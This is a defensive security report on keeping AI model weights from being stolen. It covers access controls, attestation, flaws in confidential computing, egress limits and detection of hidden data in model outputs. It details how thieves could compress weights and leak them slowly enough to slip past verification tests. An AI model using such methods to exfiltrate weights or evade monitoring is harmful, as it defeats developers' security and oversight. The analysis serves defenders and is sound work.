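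Each extra copy also gives a thief another chance. If a company keeps the weights at ten sites and a thief has an independent 1% chance of success at each, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. A developer with customers around the world can't run its model from one building, but it can keep an unreleased model in very few places.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo recommends that even insiders access the weights through hardened interfaces that limit what they can request and how fast. Staff who need more freedom would work on a network with no outside connection.

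### Two people and a time limit

Anthropic's two-party control requires a colleague's approval for each request to read the weights, and the permission soon expires, which limits how often a stolen account is useful. An engineer who gets three two-hour permissions a week can read the weights for 6 of the week's 168 hours, or less than 4% of the time. But malicious code on the engineer's laptop can wait for those hours, so time limits work better against stolen logins than against infected machines.

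Thiergart and colleagues want stricter rules for any operation on the weights or their keys. They would require at least one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They also suggest splitting a key into parts held by different people. An intruder who controls the approval software can forge an approval but not the missing part of a key.

Exceptions can undermine these controls. An automated job that can read the weights without approval is a more attractive target for an intruder than an engineer who needs approval. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, which suggests that some existed.

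### How a key reaches the chip

Two-party control governs requests from people, but most of the time a machine needs the weights to serve customers. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic releases the key only to hardware that can show what software it is running:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a key management service, a system that stores keys and decides who may use them.
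2. The machine that will run the model starts a loading program inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read.
3. The hardware calculates a hash of the program and signs a report containing it, a process called attestation. The report also includes a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the protected area can read.
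4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved programs. If both are correct, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The program recovers the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

An intruder who controls the rest of the machine can block this exchange but can't read the key. Modifying the loading program changes its hash, so the service rejects the request.

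The design relies on assumptions that an intruder could still break. The intruder could corrupt the program before anyone approves it, by breaking into the computers that build it. The defence is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and check that the results match. The intruder could also run an old version with a known flaw, if the company forgot to remove it from the approved list. Finally, the intruder could steal the secret that the hardware uses to sign its reports, and then forge a report for a machine with no protection.

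### Where to keep the key service

The exchange is only as safe as the rules the key service follows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account with a cloud company | Ready-made, often with built-in support for attestation | An administrator or the cloud company can change the rules |
| The developer's own machine | The cloud company can't change the rules | The developer has to build it securely, and requests cross an outside network |
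| Inside the protected area | The key never leaves it | It is hard to build, partly because some protected areas have no permanent storage |

Keeping the decryption keys in the cloud account is more convenient, but an intruder who gains administrator control of the account can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit one rule to allow decryption, and read the weights without attacking a chip. A company that counts the people with access to its weights should therefore include everyone who can edit those rules. For SL4 and SL5, RAND calls for keys to be generated and stored inside the protected area.

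The paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This suits a dangerous research model that runs occasionally, but it's less practical for a product that starts new machines all day. For that kind of product, it's more realistic to log every decryption and investigate unexpected ones.

### Signed code inside a weight enclave

Whereas a protected area isolates one program on one machine, the weight enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues propose would each isolate a group of machines. These machines would do the training, fine-tuning and other work that needs direct access to the weights. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only signed code.

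The accelerators would also stop relying on their host, the ordinary computer that feeds them work. Each would keep its keys in a separate component that the host can't read, and would have an identity built in during manufacture. The accelerator would cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and restore it only after encrypting the results. An intruder who took over the host would see only encrypted data.

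Signatures leave one difficult gap, which is that a compromised host may combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues find that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest having the accelerator check the order of operations, or bundling operations into larger units verified in advance. They don't yet know whether either approach will work for training or for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

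### The limits of today's chips

Nvidia already sells part of this protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's confidential mode covers the weights in the main processor, in the accelerator's memory and on the links between them. The system still depends on the main processor. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a virtual machine there holds the sensitive data before the accelerator receives it and can fully configure the accelerator. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's processor protection can therefore expose the weights even if Nvidia's protection has no flaws.

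Researchers keep finding such flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts a root secret behind the attestation reports of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with the company's current form of protection. The attack exploits outdated firmware, the chip's built-in software. AMD had tied the signing key to the firmware version so that an updated chip could prove it was updated, but the attack undermines that proof on these processors. A developer can have its key service refuse all Milan processors.

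Physical attacks are harder to rule out. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites three recent attacks on confidential computing: BadRAM (2025), Battering RAM (2026) and TEE.fail (2026). *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites another, WireTap, which broke Intel's SGX protection on servers. Someone who can tamper with a server's memory hardware may therefore be able to defeat the server's protections. The title of the Battering RAM paper describes its attacks as low-cost.

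Thiergart and colleagues noted that manufacturers exclude such attacks from their threat models. That is reasonable for a product specification, but the developer must then find its own protection against a bribed technician. Part of that protection is knowing where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* proposes a way to prove which data centre a confidential machine runs in, and a key service could use such proof to withhold keys from machines outside guarded buildings.

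Confidential computing is still worth using against a remote intruder who has taken over the host, which is far more common than tampering with memory hardware. But designs that shield only part of the computation to save time can lose this protection. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports an attack that recovered the weights from one such system.

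Better hardware will take years. Nevo wants the US government to fund tamper-resistant AI hardware and to share anti-tamper technology that it has kept to itself. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available by then. They urge developers to approach manufacturers while the chips are still being designed.

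### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

Encrypting the weights makes their key a target, and a key is much easier to smuggle out than the weights. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes, so a cap on outbound data meant to stop terabytes from leaving would not stop it. The thief still has to take the encrypted file, but systems that store encrypted files are often less protected than those that store readable ones.

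The best-documented recent theft of such a key happened at Microsoft. In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group called Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the case for the US government and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, the digital passes a mail server uses to identify people. The group could use the key to make its own passes without stealing anyone's password.

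Several failures made the key so powerful. Microsoft created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed. The company replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. Staff received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open the accounts of companies and government departments.

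The US State Department noticed the theft before Microsoft did, because the department's security team had written a custom alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. By the time the department noticed, the group had downloaded about 60,000 of its emails.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the theft, but when the review ended in March 2024 it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. The same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's compromised device, which Microsoft had acquired when it bought another company, but Microsoft had no evidence that this intrusion led to the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board also reports that industry researchers link Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora and to the theft of RSA's SecurID data. If they are right,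 the group has been stealing authentication secrets for well over a decade.

The case supports keeping keys in hardware that never releases them, replacing them automatically and limiting each to one purpose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise advise against using one key for too many copies of a model. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen signing key in June 2023, the group lost its access and went back to phishing. But a developer can't cancel a decryption key for a file that a thief has already copied, because the old key will always open that copy. Replacing the key protects only the copies the developer still has.

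### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

A thief may also take an encrypted file without its key and wait for a way to decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed this risk in 2025, along with a mathematical breakthrough against the algorithms that protect weights. Such breakthroughs no longer look remote. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

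They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the protection of any developer's weights. The consequences would depend on which part of the system used a weakened algorithm:

- If it encrypted the weights, a thief might be able to read a stolen file without the key.
- If it protected keys in transit, somebody who had recorded the exchange might recover a key from it.
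- If it signed attestation reports or code, an intruder might pass off a malicious machine or program as an approved one.

Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported other results, against a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Those results affected no systems in use and don't indicate what the December statement concerns.

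New encryption can't protect a file somebody has already taken, so a developer planning its own switch should guard encrypted copies almost as carefully as readable ones. It should first switch the models whose theft would still matter in several years. An old model loses much of its commercial value as better ones appear, but if it can help someone build a weapon, it will still be able to do so when the encryption fails.

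### Weights on other companies' computers

Cohere's *Security Model* explains that, without confidential computing, a cloud company can read anything in the memory of the machines it rents out. Cohere is an AI developer that sells a protected service.

In 2025 this led to a dispute on the online forum LessWrong, which Habryka runs. Anthropic's safety policy promised to make the company "highly protected" against most attackers, and listed corporate espionage teams among them. Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise, for three reasons:

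1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres.
2. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
3. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but he declined to discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a policy update of 14 May 2025 had addressed the concern by excluding "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

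Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy and doubted that executives would approve such a theft. He thought "insider" could naturally include people at a partner company, but later explained that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that most data centre managers are not authorised to access the weights, so the exclusion would not cover them. Karnofsky was not sure, but guessed that they would find it quite difficult to take the weights. He said he would push for a clearer policy.

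Another commenter challenged the technical premise, writing that Amazon's Nitro system gives Amazon staff no way to access customers' data and that the security firm NCC Group had examined that claim and found no gaps. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs implied that current data centres fell short.

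Habryka has the better argument about the wording. The policy listed "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams, and few readers would consider a Google executive an insider at Anthropic. The technical question is still open, since the published physical attacks make the worry plausible but don't show that anyone could take Claude's weights from these data centres. Habryka also considered an attempt unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think one worth the risk within a year.

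A state that compromises a cloud company is a more likely threat than a disloyal executive and could gain much of the same access. Anthropic requires its partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including code review by several people, audit logs and approval for access. These controls help against a single dishonest technician or a stolen login. If an attacker controls the cloud company's systems, a developer also needs decryption keys that the cloud company can't release.

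### What the controls cost researchers

These controls most burden the people who work with the weights every day. If 60 researchers each request access four times a day, and a colleague spends three minutes checking each request, the checks take 12 hours of staff time a day. Permissions that last all day would reduce this to three hours, but would let an attacker who hijacked an account use its access all day.

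Requiring signed code would make some research impractical. A researcher who studies a model's internals may change a program dozens of times in an afternoon, and would have to wait for tests and a signature after each change. Thiergart and colleagues would allow unsigned experimental code outside the weight enclave, in confined environments with limited permissions. Researchers could develop a method there on a less sensitive model, then submit the finished program to run on the protected one. This won't help when the behaviour they want to study appears only in the strongest model.

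Automation can shorten the wait. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, and said in 2025 that its stricter rules for changing code had not significantly slowed its engineers. Those rules were much less demanding than a ban on interactive coding, so Anthropic's experience is little evidence of how much a weight enclave would slow engineers.

A company could also approve a flexible research tool once and let people change its settings without a new signature. A tool that only measures how strongly chosen parts of a model respond to a prompt would be fairly safe. But researchers will want more options, and each added option gives an intruder another operation to combine with the rest. With enough options, using the tool would amount to the interactive coding that the enclave was supposed to prevent.

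## Limiting how much data can leave

A thief who can read the decrypted weights still has to move terabytes out of the network. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave, can make that slow even if the thief controls every server behind it. If the only wire out of a group of machines carries at most 100 GB a day, sending a terabyte takes at least ten days, whatever software the machines run. Ryan Greenblatt described the idea for AI models in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* and credited several other people with parts of it.

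The limit works because weights take up far more space than text. A page of English takes up about 3 KB, so a terabyte would hold more than 300 million pages. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) calculates that sending out 2 TB of weights at 1 GB a day would take 2,000 days. That is about five and a half years, by which time few people would still want the model.

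### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 draft

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits in May 2025 without giving a figure for the cap. It called them more unusual than its other controls, most of which follow established practice. It expects to lower the limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before someone noticed. Meanwhile, unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft, and security systems can then block the traffic.

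To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, which also made it better at detecting and responding to intruders. It sees the limits as preparation for a time when it may have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. But the security standard that includes these limits doesn't cover states that specifically target the company, so Anthropic did not claim that the limits would stop such a state.

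For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want a hardware device at the edge of each weight enclave to enforce a cap on outgoing data, even if nobody detects the attempted theft. The developer would set the cap based on the model's size and how long it wants a theft to take. For example, with a cap of 1.8 GB a day, removing 2 TB of uncompressed weights would take three years. The draft also calls for developers to test the cap by trying to get data out.

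Staff would have to send less data out of the enclave to stay under a low cap. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results inside the enclave before sending them out, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. These measures are realistic for an unreleased model that only staff use, because the cap doesn't have to allow for customer traffic.

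### How low the limit can go

A model that serves the public is harder to protect this way, because the developer can't set the cap below what customers need. A LessWrong post, *text compression can help secure model weights*, estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model's weights take up about 1 TB. With a cap of 1 TB a day, stealing the weights would take about a day. One commenter put both figures at 1 to 10 TB, counting the text from a single data centre, so the theft could take anywhere from about two and a half hours to ten days.

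These are worst cases, in which the thief replaces every answer with stolen data. Another commenter objected that somebody would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours, and the post's author agreed. A thief who wants to stay hidden can replace only some of the answers. But the developer has to set the cap above normal demand to handle busy hours, and the thief may be able to use the spare capacity.

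Developers could lower the cap by compressing answers before they leave the protected area and expanding them on the other side. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested several ways to do this. All of them use a language model's ability to predict text, since predictable text takes fewer bits to send. If a developer sends 1 TB of text a day and could compress all of it equally well, the results would mean roughly this:

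| Treatment of the answers | Size left | Daily cap | Days to remove 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 TB | 1 |
| Compression that preserves every word | 10% | 100 GB | 10 |
| The model shortens its answer, then compresses it | 3% | 30 GB | 33 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 0.6–4 GB | 250–1,700 |

The last method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected area tries to solve the customer's problem, then revises its solution using ten yes-or-no answers from the strong model inside, so only ten bits have to leave. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the strong model's side can run a copy of the small model to work out what it would ask.

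This method isn't ready for customers. Rinberg and colleagues looked at problems that the small model had failed and the strong model could solve. With the ten answers, the small model solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Much of the gain did not come from the strong model. When the small model answered its own questions, it still solved 19% to 67% of the problems on the easier tests.

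Shortening answers is more practical, but the 3% figure comes from mathematics and programming problems, where it's easy to check that the shorter version is still correct. Customers who want a long report or an exact piece of code may not accept a summary. Compression that preserves every word avoids this problem and could still gain the developer about ten days. Greenblatt gave about a 60% chance that serious work on compression and upload limits would be a useful defence, even if it provided no strong guarantee.

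### A formula for the length of a theft

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled a thief who controls the servers that answer customers. The servers can send data only to customers, and the developer inspects the format of everything that leaves. The thief therefore opens fake accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. The number of days this takes is

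*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*),

where

- *M* is the size of the model,
- *c* is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses it, so 1/16 for a 16-fold reduction,
- *E* is the amount of data each user receives per day,
- *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and
- *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

If the developer has a chance *p* of detecting the thief on each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

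Brown and colleagues applied this to a model with 1.8 trillion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers and so about 3.6 TB in size. They assumed that the thief could control at most 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of 100 million daily users, and hide data in at most a tenth of the output. With those maximum values, the formula gives these times:

| What an average user receives each day | Amount of data | Full-size weights | Compressed to 1/32 |
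|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

For a service that sends only text, compression would cut the time a thief needs from 6,000 days to 188. With *p* at 0.1% a day, the value Brown and colleagues use, that would raise the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to about 83%. The type of output matters even more than compression, because adding one image per user shortens the theft 51-fold.

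A thief who sends more data each day is probably easier to detect, which helps the defender, but the model leaves this out. Brown and colleagues list the omission among its limitations.

### How small a stolen model can get

Companies already compress models to make them run faster and use less memory, but they have to stop before the quality suffers. A thief can compress a model further and repair the stolen copy afterwards with some extra training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

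Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They compressed each model to several sizes, repaired the compressed versions, and evaluated them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits left per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Score before | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
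| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The paper's headline claim of 16-fold compression with little loss is based on the second row, where the reduction is closer to 14-fold. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at an 11-fold reduction. But its repair training used only 50 million tokens instead of 1 billion, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress.

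Brown and colleagues suspect the opposite. When they compressed the 70 billion weights of Llama-3-70B, the values stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per weight, and they suggested that a 160-fold reduction might be possible. They did not repair that model or test whether it could still answer questions. Nobody has published such a test on a leading model, which may have a thousand times as many weights as Qwen2-1.5B. A developer would be sensible to plan for a 16-fold reduction, without assuming that every thief can achieve it. To keep a theft taking three years, the developer would then have to lower the daily cap from 1.8 GB to about 0.11 GB.

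The compression itself might give the thief away, because it takes computing time and storage on the victim's servers. Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of changing the weights to help the defender:

- They trained a model to be harder to compress. This increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%.
- They rearranged the weights at intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. They found that an attacker could largely undo this, at least for a single layer of the model.
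- They hid a mark in the weights recording when and where that copy was in use. The mark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

A company could use the mark to find out which data centre a stolen copy came from, though not to prevent the theft. Knowing the source would help the company close the route before the next model is ready.

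### Checking answers against a trusted rerun

In the formula, *s* is the share of an answer that can carry hidden data. A developer can reduce *s* by checking the answers. A simple filter can flag text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as long strings of random characters. A skilled thief can evade that filter by making the altered answers read naturally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a stronger check, based on the fact that the developer can find out what the model should have said. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a computer produces that randomness from a starting number called a seed. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose the same tokens. If it doesn't, somebody may have changed the answer. The check has five steps:

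1. A system outside the model's servers records each prompt, answer and seed, together with the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random, so that the thief can't predict which answers it will check.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the answer together. This is several times faster than writing the answer again, because the server can process all the tokens at once.
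4. It classes each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous, depending on how likely an honest server would have been to choose it.
5. The security team investigates if too many tokens look wrong.

Honest servers don't always produce identical output from the same input. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which changes with the number of customers being served at that moment. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could change this way, so a thief can hide data in these choices but has few of them to use.

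Verification limits how much a thief can leak through the model's answers. If the verifier would accept any of *k* tokens at some point in an answer, the thief's choice there carries log₂ *k* bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. A free choice from the model's vocabulary would carry about 17 bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, the total came to less than 0.5% of what the thief could otherwise send. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a developer with 1 TB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

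The paper distinguishes three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before people can respond. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a security team time to step in. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. An egress limit can turn a fast theft into an intermediate one, and the check is meant to turn an intermediate theft into a slow one.

The developer can check a random sample of answers instead of every one. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A single altered answer isn't enough to prove a theft, so the verifier needs to find many more altered answers.

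The ceiling holds only if the thief does not control the verification server, the records or the source of the seeds, and has no other way to send data out, such as the timing of the answers. The verification server also holds a copy of the weights, but it only has to send out its verdicts, so its cap can be far lower than the cap on the servers that answer customers.

### When to raise an alarm

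Honest tokens sometimes fail the check, and the paper gives two different figures for how often. The abstract puts the false-alarm rate per token below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. In a 500-token answer, the higher rate would produce at least one false alarm 99% of the time, and the lower rate about 5% of the time.

Later results point to the lower figure. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tried the earlier check on four open models. Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers. For Llama-3.2-3B, the check raised at least one false alarm in 98.4% of series of 250 honest answers. That works out to about four falsely flagged answers in 250, or a little under 0.01% of tokens.

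Even that rate is too high for a simple alarm. The 2025 paper left each developer to decide how many flagged tokens should trigger a response. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the strictest rule, which raises the alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off in nearly every series of honest answers. It also missed every attack by a thief who could not see the seed, because the altered tokens were all classed as suspicious rather than dangerous.

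On Qwen3-30B-A3B, that attack could leak an estimated 0.12 bits per token, or about 0.7% of the 17 bits a freely chosen token would carry. This exceeds the 0.5% ceiling that the earlier paper calculated for the same model. So the ceiling holds only if the developer also responds to an excess of merely suspicious tokens.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced the alarm with a score that builds up evidence over many answers. The verifier looks for a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, because the two leading tokens were not close to a tie. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the verifier multiplies it by

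1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* controls how strongly the score reacts. If *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. When honest answers contain mismatches 10% of the time, the average factor is 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow, but it climbs if a thief causes mismatches more often than that.

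The full method averages seven such scores, each using a different definition of "close to a tie", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. With honest traffic, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only if the developer measures *q* while it knows the servers are clean, and measures it again whenever its software or its customers' requests change substantially.

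The table shows how often the new test raised an alarm within 250 answers. In the last column, the thief knows the seed and can make the changes look more like rounding errors.

| Model | Thief without the seed | Thief with the seed, at the highest leak rate tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% |

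The test caught the thief who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and it never raised a false alarm. It is weak against a thief who knows the seed and leaks data slowly. It also missed some of these slow leaks on the first two models when the thief leaked less per token. The last two models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. They produced more mismatches even when no one was leaking data, which made leaks harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

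Developers can improve on these results by keeping the seed on a separate system, so that a thief who takes over the model's servers is in the weaker position. They can also measure honest behaviour on far more than the 125 answers used here to estimate *q*, which would allow a less cautious estimate and a more sensitive test. Hiding the model's token probabilities from customers would probably also help, because the simulated thief's accomplice needed them to decode the message. Anthropic's interface already hides them, but a thief could switch to a slower method that doesn't need them.

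### Twelve days instead of 200

The 200-day figure holds only if the weights can't be compressed. If the thief can shrink them 16-fold, as Brown and colleagues claim, the 200 days become 12.5. With a 0.57% daily chance of detection, the rate implied by the median dwell time for espionage, the developer's chance of catching the thief in time falls from about 68% to 7%.

Those two numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

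| Assumption | Days needed | Chance of catching the thief |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 200 | 68% |
| 16-fold compression | 12.5 | 7% |
| 5-fold compression, as in the best result for Qwen2-7B | 40 | 20% |
| Weights already stored at 8 bits, so 8-fold compression | 25 | 13% |
| Weights already stored at 4 bits, so 4-fold compression | 50 | 25% |
| 16-fold compression of a 5 TB model | 62.5 | 30% |
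| 16-fold compression and a 5% daily chance of detection | 12.5 | 47% |

The rows on stored precision show that a file's size on disk is a poor guide to how long a theft would take, unless the developer also knows how much the weights have already been compressed. Brown and colleagues started from 16-bit weights, but companies often run their models at 8 or 4 bits. A 1 TB file of 4-bit weights has already had most of the compression, so a thief can shrink it only about 4-fold. Storing a model at lower precision doesn't protect it, because the thief's final file would be the same size either way.

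A thief who accepts a slower leak may also evade the new test. The highest rate it missed completely on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.03 bits per token, or about 0.18% of what a freely chosen token could carry. At that rate, a 1 TB model would take around 560 days to leave, or 35 days after 16-fold compression. If the developer had a 0.57% chance each day of catching the thief by other means, the chance over those 35 days would be 18%. A real service sends far more than the 250 answers tested, so a longer test might catch this leak, but only if the thief causes more mismatches than the developer allows for in honest traffic.

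All of these figures are pessimistic in assuming that the thief can collect every answer the developer sends out. Normally each answer goes only to the customer who asked for it, so the thief would need fake accounts. If those accounts received 0.2% of the traffic, in line with Brown and colleagues' limit on accounts, the 12.5 days would become 6,250 days, or about 17 years. To finish within a year, the thief would need accounts that received about 3.4% of the traffic.

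For a text service, controlling who receives the answers may be at least as useful as inspecting what they contain. The developer can verify the identity of its largest customers, investigate groups of accounts that behave alike, and block any outgoing message that doesn't answer a recorded request. These measures fail if the thief can also read other customers' answers, for instance by taking over the system that passes them on.

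### Where a cap helps less

Some developers train one model across several data centres, which must exchange large amounts of data during training. A cap low enough to stop a theft would also stop this exchange. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule that data above the cap must travel on encrypted drives may make such training infeasible. They speculate that sites could instead train separately and exchange updates by drive once a day. They also leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link well enough against a state. Until someone can, developers may have to choose between a strict cap and training at several sites.

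Services that offer images, speech or video are harder to protect because a thief can smuggle out far more data in these than in text. The check against a trusted rerun has so far been tried only on text. One remedy is to put a strict cap on the data leaving the language model's environment and have separate systems outside it produce the media from short written instructions. Brown and colleagues propose something similar. The media systems' weights would then have weaker protection, and the remedy doesn't work for a single model that produces text, images and speech together.

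A cap on the network doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt, the 2025 paper, and Brown and colleagues all exclude this case from their estimates. Developers need guards, searches and encrypted storage to prevent it. The cap may make this kind of theft more likely, because a thief who can't use the network has more reason to recruit someone inside the building. But recruiting an insider is slower and riskier than sending a file, so the developer still benefits from the cap.

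Caps are weakest against small files. Decryption keys can fit through any usable connection, and so can many of the algorithmic secrets that improve a model. Companies also adapt models for particular tasks with small sets of extra weights, often 10 to 200 MB. The LessWrong post on text compression considers a team that runs a public model with private extra weights and sends out about 0.7 GB of data a day. Even if the team capped its traffic at that amount, a thief could steal the extra weights in between 20 minutes and 8 hours. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise warn that a leak too slow to steal a whole model can still carry small secrets.

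## What a thief can take or damage besides the weights

The argument for last-step protection depends on the attacker having to read, decrypt and remove the weights. Some attackers want something else, or will accept it if they can't get the weights, and they may never encounter the controls around the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to protect their research, their software, the data that goes into their models and the answers that come out, as well as their most capable models. They want all of this to stay secret, accurate and available, because a state may be satisfied with preventing a rival from using its best models.

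### Training methods and research ideas

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include new model architectures, ways of cleaning training data, and tricks for running a finished model on fewer chips.

These ideas are valuable because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved it about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress cuts the requirement to an eighth. A thief would gain less than this from any one company, because the figure covers the whole field and includes published methods.

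A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights are a single model that works immediately but will become outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but with chips, data and skilled engineers they could have made all their later models much more useful. A criminal group without these resources would have to sell the idea, while a state with its own AI industry could use it directly.

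Guarding the weights helps protect the methods a little, because a thief can infer some of them from the weights. But the methods are also in code, documents and chat messages, and researchers know them.

### A phone call or a glance at a screen

RAND's 2024 report advised companies to keep weights on servers and off laptops, starting at security level 2 (SL2), so that attackers can't steal them from employees' devices. Companies can't do the same with research ideas, since researchers write them on laptops, discuss them in meetings and remember them when they leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think complete isolation may be impossible.

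Ideas also lack a "size defense". A limit on outbound data can delay the theft of a terabyte file, but it can't stop the theft of a few lines of text. Experts at RAND's workshop said even the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The researchers list 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the earlier report on weights. The six additions are:

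- drawing ideas out of employees in conversation
- obtaining them from former employees
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside the premises
- looking over somebody's shoulder at a screen
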